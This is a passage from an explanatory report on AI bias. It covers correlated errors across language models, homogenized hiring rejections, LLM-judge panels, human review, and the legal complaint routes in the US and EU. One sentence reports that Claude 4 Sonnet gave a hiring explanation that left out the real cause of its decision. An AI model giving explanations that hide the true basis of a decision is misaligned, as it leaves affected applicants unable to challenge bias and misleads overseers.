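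Restoring a backup cannot fix a fault that every saved version shares, such as a tendency to rank disabled applicants lower. Another company's model might not have this bias, but it could have a different one, so the organisation should run its bias tests on that model before needing it as a fallback.

### When every employer rejects the same person

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. The employers' errors may be independent, or all three may use one model that makes the same decision about a given applicant every time.

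| Wrongly rejected by | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No employer | 5,120 people | 8,000 people |
| One employer | 3,840 | 0 |
| Two employers | 960 | 0 |
| All three | 80 (0.8%) | 2,000 (20%) |

Each column contains 6,000 wrongful rejections, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. The shared model affects fewer people but leaves 25 times as many with no offer.

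Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization: the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it as

homogenization = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ product of the separate failure rates

A value of 1 means shared failures are as common as chance predicts. In the example, the shared model scores 0.20 ÷ 0.20³, or 25. A high value isn't always unjust, since every law firm can fairly turn down someone who hasn't passed the bar exam.

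Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether systems built from the same components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably increased homogenization on three fairness datasets. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task. Two recruiting tools built on one model therefore won't necessarily reject the same applicants, though the experiments used models much older than those behind today's assistants.

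NIST's final profile describes algorithmic monoculture as a vulnerability to correlated failures, such as those caused by unexpected shocks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) had already shown that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators.

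The reason is that a second, independent ranking can correct the first. Suppose there are three candidates, and a ranking becomes half as likely with each swap of neighbouring candidates that separates it from the true order. If both firms use the same ranking, they miss the best candidate whenever it places her last, which happens 14% of the time. With two independent rankings of the same accuracy, they miss her 12% of the time. A shared algorithm must be accurate enough to make up for the loss of the second ranking.

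Later theory suggests that the overall loss may be small. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine many models. In its simulations, a shared combination performed best, separate models came close behind, and a single shared model did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Both results concern totals, so even when the total loss is small, every employer may still reject the same people.

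### Do different models make different mistakes?

Switching to another vendor's model helps only if that model fails on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so errors may become less varied as models improve.

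Models agree partly because of the questions they are asked. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on the answer options and on how likely models in general are to choose the wrong ones. Correcting for this helps explain why two models agree, but it doesn't change the outcome for a person both models get wrong.

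Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Up to 20 employers used the same job description, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all employers used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If the decisions were unrelated, the figure would be 0.3% (0.75^20). Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but still many more than unrelated decisions would have. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

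The correlation between two companies' models can differ greatly between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was 0.74, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks was 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The two studies measured error differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. An organisation that wants two independent models should test them on its own task.

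Models from different vendors can share demographic biases too. Wang, Shen and Thaler found similar patterns in models from every vendor they tested. By contrast, they note that a minority of employers accounts for much of human hiring discrimination. The disability penalty varied more between vendors, so a disabled applicant's chances could depend on which vendor an employer uses.

### Panels of models and models as judges

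Developers often have several models vote on whether an answer is acceptable. If the models make the same mistakes, the panel contains fewer independent opinions than it appears to. Researchers estimate the number as

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points on this dataset and lost to the best single judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people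 disagree, so a panel may do better on clearer cases.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt.

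Voting can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong, so *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calculates the largest possible gain from combining models as the best model's error rate minus the rate at which all models fail together. All the models failed on 5.2% of one set of maths problems. If the best model alone failed on 8%, choosing perfectly among the models' answers would cut the error rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, which leaves more room for improvement, but the system would still need a way to recognise the right answer.

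The same problem arises when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If a judge and an assistant both fail to recognise a coded insult, the assistant will pass its toxicity test. Kim and colleagues didn't measure toxicity, so their results can't show how often this happens. They recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against correct answers, which for toxicity would mean human labels.

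In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) propose a check that needs no labels. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

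### What variety costs

A less similar checker can be worse if it is also less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues give the share of false claims that two models both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims. A checker with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.36 would let 4.2% of false claims through. A more independent checker, with a correlation of 0.26 but an error rate of 20%, would let 5.1% through.

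In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Both methods used the models' internal activations instead of their written answers.

Kim and colleagues found similar results when they simulated a whole job market. Employers hired the strongest applicants most reliably when they all used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random. Applicants who found jobs also got closer to their first choice when every employer used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. When employers' decisions were unrelated, people who could apply widely had a larger advantage.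 Sending 30 applications instead of one made them about seven times as likely to get a job, compared with twice as likely when every employer used the same model.

Using several models inside one organisation can also lead to inconsistent treatment. Opioid recommendations differed widely between the models in Young and Matthews' pain study, so a hospital that sent each case to whichever model was available would treat similar patients by different standards. The hospital would also have to test each model for bias, set thresholds for each one and repeat this work after every update.

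An employer can avoid the inconsistency by using one model, or one fixed combination, for all its applicants. Variety then depends on other employers choosing differently, which no single employer controls.

### Human review

A person can check a model's decisions while it is running or take over when it fails. NIST's final profile recommends human moderation where models perform poorly, and the draft also asked organisations to train reviewers on the system's potential biases. Manual processing works as a fallback only if enough trained staff are available. For example, if a system ranks 4,000 CVs a day and a recruiter can read 40, replacing the system would take 100 recruiters.

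People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors. Human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, while Kohli's nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because their majority vote defined the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, compared with an average of 0.77 among its three models.

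But those people worked without seeing an AI's suggestion, while a reviewer usually sees the model's score first. NIST warns that automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, can worsen both bias and homogenization. It gives no figures for how often reviewers defer, so its warning doesn't establish how independent reviewers remain after seeing the suggestion.

The difference could be large. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20 qualified applicants, and a reviewer working alone would wrongly reject one in five. If the reviewer judges all 20 afresh, about four stay rejected. If the reviewer confirms 15 of the rejections without reconsidering them and judges only the other five afresh, about 16 stay rejected.

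An organisation can measure this by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the model's suggestion, and by inserting a few suggestions it knows are wrong. NIST also recommends recording when people override the system. A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean the model is usually right or the reviewers have stopped checking.

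## What can users and affected people do about a harmful output?

An organisation's human reviewers see only the cases it sends them, while people outside the organisation have to notice the harm themselves. Their options depend on whether they used the system or are the subject of its output.

A user sees the output and can report it in the product. An affected person is someone the output depicts, describes or judges, and may never have used the system. If a man asks an image generator for a nude picture of a colleague, he is the user and is unlikely to complain. The colleague may learn of the picture only when it reaches her workplace, and may not know which system made it. A rejected job applicant can know even less, because she sees the rejection but not the score that led to it.

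Either kind of complaint has to go through the same stages. Someone reports the output, the provider acknowledges the report, and a reviewer examines it and decides. The person can appeal if the decision goes against them. A remedy, if there is one, comes only after these stages.

### Reporting a chatbot's answer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users mark an answer as bad and add a comment. This works fairly well for toxicity, because the provider receives the answer together with the conversation that led to it. But this feedback mostly benefits later users, and it doesn't commit the provider to a decision or a reply. If a filter blocks a user's legitimate request or the provider suspends their account, the user needs a decision and a way to appeal it.

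An affected person without an account needs a way to report an output outside the chat. Google and OpenAI have web forms for reporting content, and OpenAI also accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. Providing evidence is difficult because the user has the prompt and the original answer, while the affected person may have only a screenshot.

It helps to save the full answer, the date and the name of the model, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and repeating it may not reproduce the problem. If a prompt produces a demeaning answer once in 50 attempts, a reviewer who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^10). Sexual images of children are an exception. Copying them can itself be a crime, so it is safer to record and report the web address.

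The number of reports a provider receives is a poor measure of how well it handles them. A rise could be due to more harmful answers or a more visible report button. Outsiders could judge the provider much better from the median time to a decision, the share of reports upheld and the share of decisions reversed on appeal, especially with separate figures for users and affected people.

### Removing intimate images in the United States

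The strongest removal right covers only intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which include AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms have had to comply with the removal requirement since 19 May 2026.

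The person shown, or someone acting for them, must make the request in writing and sign it. The request must include enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person believes in good faith that they did not consent, and contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, says in its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* that people without an account have the same protection. It also advises platforms to number each request and tell the person whether they removed the image and, if not, why. The Act doesn't explicitly require either step.

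The law leaves out a lot of harmful content. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so many of the bikini pictures Grok made would probably fall outside it. An obvious cartoon or demeaning text would also fall outside it. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones, which may not include a cropped version.

Which AI products the law covers is also unclear. A platform qualifies if it serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", or if it regularly publishes or makes available intimate images without consent. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the Act doesn't define "primarily". According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the test appears to apply to each service separately. A public gallery attached to an image generator might therefore qualify even if the generator's private chat does not.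 An image that stays in a private chat may not count as published.

The Act gives platforms a reason to remove images when in doubt. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability if the circumstances made its publication appear unlawful, while failing to act can cost the platform $53,088 per violation. The person who posted the image has no right of appeal under the Act. This is reasonable when the image is a faked nude, but a false complaint could also get a lawful picture removed.

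A victim whose request is still unanswered after the 48-hour deadline can complain to the FTC at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC (2026) explains in its guidance for businesses that these complaints help its investigations. A complaint is not an appeal on the individual image, and the Act doesn't give the victim a right to sue the platform for missing the deadline.

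Early enforcement against platforms consisted of letters. Just before the deadline, the FTC's chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties, according to the FTC (2026). Later in May the FTC warned 12 companies that appeared to have no process for removal requests. These companies offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In its FTC letter template, the agency relies on the part of the definition about services that regularly make such images available, so a company isn't exempt just because it isn't a social network.

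The Act also makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish such images. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum for publishing an image is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor, so his sentence isn't a guide to the likely sentence for publishing a single fake image.

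### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has banned nudification apps as well as regulating what people post with them. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It came with amendments to the AI Act that the trade publication ComplexDiscovery identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

The new AI Act text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

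The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that, for providers, the ban applies only where such output is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. Another law firm, Paul Weiss, notes that the ban therefore covers providers of general-purpose systems as well as those of purpose-built apps. A provider probably wouldn't break the rule because of one freak result, but it could if its general image generator undresses people whenever users phrase the request a certain way.

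This affects victims differently from the US law, because withdrawing a tool doesn't remove the images it has already made. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which decides whether to act against the system.

On 3 December, one day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too early to call the ban a failure. Vergnolle questions whether adding prohibitions is the best approach when regulators could enforce the existing rules more vigorously.

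### Notice and appeal under the Digital Services Act

To have a post removed in the EU, a person can use the Digital Services Act, which covers all illegal content and not only intimate images. It can be used against illegal hate speech, for example, but not against a stereotype that is merely offensive. It has no 48-hour limit, but its procedure is more complete:

1. **Notice.** Anyone, including someone who doesn't use the service, can tell a company that hosts users' content that an item is illegal. The notice should explain why and give the item's exact location.
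2. **Decision.** The company must confirm receipt if it has the person's contact details, decide in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and say how to challenge the result.
3. **Statement of reasons.** If the company removes or restricts a post, it must give the person who posted it the reasons, including whether it used automated tools.
4. **Internal complaint.** On an online platform, either the person who posted the item or the one who reported it can contest the decision free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so software can't decide alone.
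5. **Outside settlement.** Either of them can take the dispute to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but if the complainant wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

Small platforms are exempt from the last two steps. People can still go to court at any point.

The procedure suits a chatbot's public posts on a social network but is a poor fit for private answers. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides. In a chat, the user provides the question, but the company's model writes the answer. The answer may also have no web address to put in a notice, and deleting it would leave the model unchanged.

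### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it under the Digital Services Act's strictest tier of rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks.

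Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also list independent audits and transparency reports among OpenAI's duties, but they describe the scope of the designation as unsettled. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and the designation doesn't appear to separate its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They argue that ChatGPT's chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

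The duties to offer an internal appeal and take part in outside dispute settlement apply to online platforms, but the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The designation alone therefore doesn't give a person the right to appeal an answer in which ChatGPT describes them in demeaning terms.

Users may benefit more indirectly, through researchers' access to data. Researchers approved by regulators can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and whether its measures work. Other researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. With enough data, researchers could detect a pattern of worse answers for one group, which no user could see in their own chat history.

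### Data protection for people who never used the system

European data protection law can apply to an output that nobody publishes, because it covers the processing of personal data, not only its publication. It also protects people who have no relationship with the company. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how European authorities used this reasoning after the Grok scandal, treating sexualised images of identifiable people as potentially unlawful processing of their data.

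Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an investigation into whether X had a lawful basis for processing personal data, had built in safeguards and had assessed the impact beforehand. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation. Individuals can act without waiting for either regulator. They can ask a company what data it holds about them and request correction or erasure, and the company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, they can complain to the regulator for free.

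People can demand that a company erase information about them, but this can be hard to carry out. The company can delete a stored image, but it has no reliable way to remove information about one person from a trained model. Filtering out answers that mention that person's name is possible, but it would also block accurate answers and affect everyone else with the same name.

### Contesting a biased decision

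When a model's output is used in a decision about a job or a loan, removing the output doesn't help. The person wants to know why the decision went against them and to have it made again.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention, present their own view and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, which makes it harder for an employer to argue that a manager made the final choice. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

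The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on a high-risk system. Paul Weiss reports that the July amendments postponed the main duties for recruitment and credit systems to 2 December 2027, and it is uncertain how useful the right will be before then. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but federal law gives rejected job applicants no comparable general right.

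An explanation can also leave out the real cause, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test. An applicant who received such an explanation would find nothing to challenge.

People can also bring claims under discrimination law, which in the US doesn't always require proof of intent. The best-known case about AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would make Workday itself liable.

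In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. This preliminary step was not a finding that the software is biased. The ruling on vendors could matter more for shared models. If one tool rejects the same person at a hundred employers, a claim against the vendor can cover all the rejections, rather than the one covered by a claim against a single employer.

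### Why one applicant can rarely prove bias

A long run of rejections is often weak evidence of bias. If a fair process shortlisted 2% of applicants and each decision were independent, about 13% of people who applied 100 times would never be shortlisted (0.98^100).

Moderate bias is even harder to see from one person's results. Suppose a tool shortlists 50% of applicants without a disability and 47% of equally qualified disabled applicants. This three-point gap is about the average disability penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler measured in language models. A disabled applicant who applies 40 times can expect about 19 shortlistings instead of 20, and chance commonly moves the total by three in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would need about 4,300 applicants from each group. If the rates were 40% and 30%, the researcher would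 need about 350 from each.

Only the employer and the vendor have records of the thousands of other applications needed for comparison. A rejected applicant could run a counterfactual test by sending a second application, but many employers would treat that as fraud. A lawsuit is useful partly because the court can order the other side to hand over its data. A right to an explanation doesn't give the applicant this data, because it covers only their own case.

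Even a single complaint can be a useful lead. If twenty people who write in dialect report poor treatment by the same tool, an auditor can test whether the tool responds differently to dialect. The reports alone don't prove bias, because people who feel wronged are more likely to complain.

### Homogenization has no complainant

Nobody has an obvious reason to report homogenization. A student who asks for a metaphor about time and gets one about a river has a decent answer, and a teacher who finds the same metaphor in thirty essays has no single answer to report. A report button under each answer will therefore not collect evidence of homogenization, however well the provider handles reports.

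Sameness in decisions, by contrast, can leave an identifiable person without any job offer, but the applicant sees only separate refusals. Each employer may have acted lawfully, and none of them knows what the others decided. The applicant may have no legal claim unless the matching decisions also disadvantage a group that discrimination law protects.

### Does the complaint channel work for everyone?

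A complaint channel can be biased too. An English-only form, or a reviewer who mistakes dialect for aggression, will favour some complainants over others. NIST suggested in 2024 that organisations check for such bias.

Two groups can have the same share of complaints upheld even when harmed people in one group are much less likely to get a remedy, because not everyone who is harmed complains. Suppose a system harms 1,000 people in each group, and 300 people complain in the first group but only 60 in the second. If the provider upholds half the complaints from each group, 15% of the people harmed in the first group get a remedy, compared with 3% in the second.

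The provider can't get the 1,000 figure from its own records, because people who never complain don't appear in them. It could survey a sample of users, though that would miss affected people who don't use the product. It could also have testers submit matched reports about the same output in different languages and dialects, then compare how many are acknowledged, how long decisions take and what the decisions are.

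It isn't clear that any major chatbot provider publishes such a test. The New York State Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools suggest that one could require few resources. Those calls did not compare groups, but comparing callers with different accents or languages would have required little more than additional callers.
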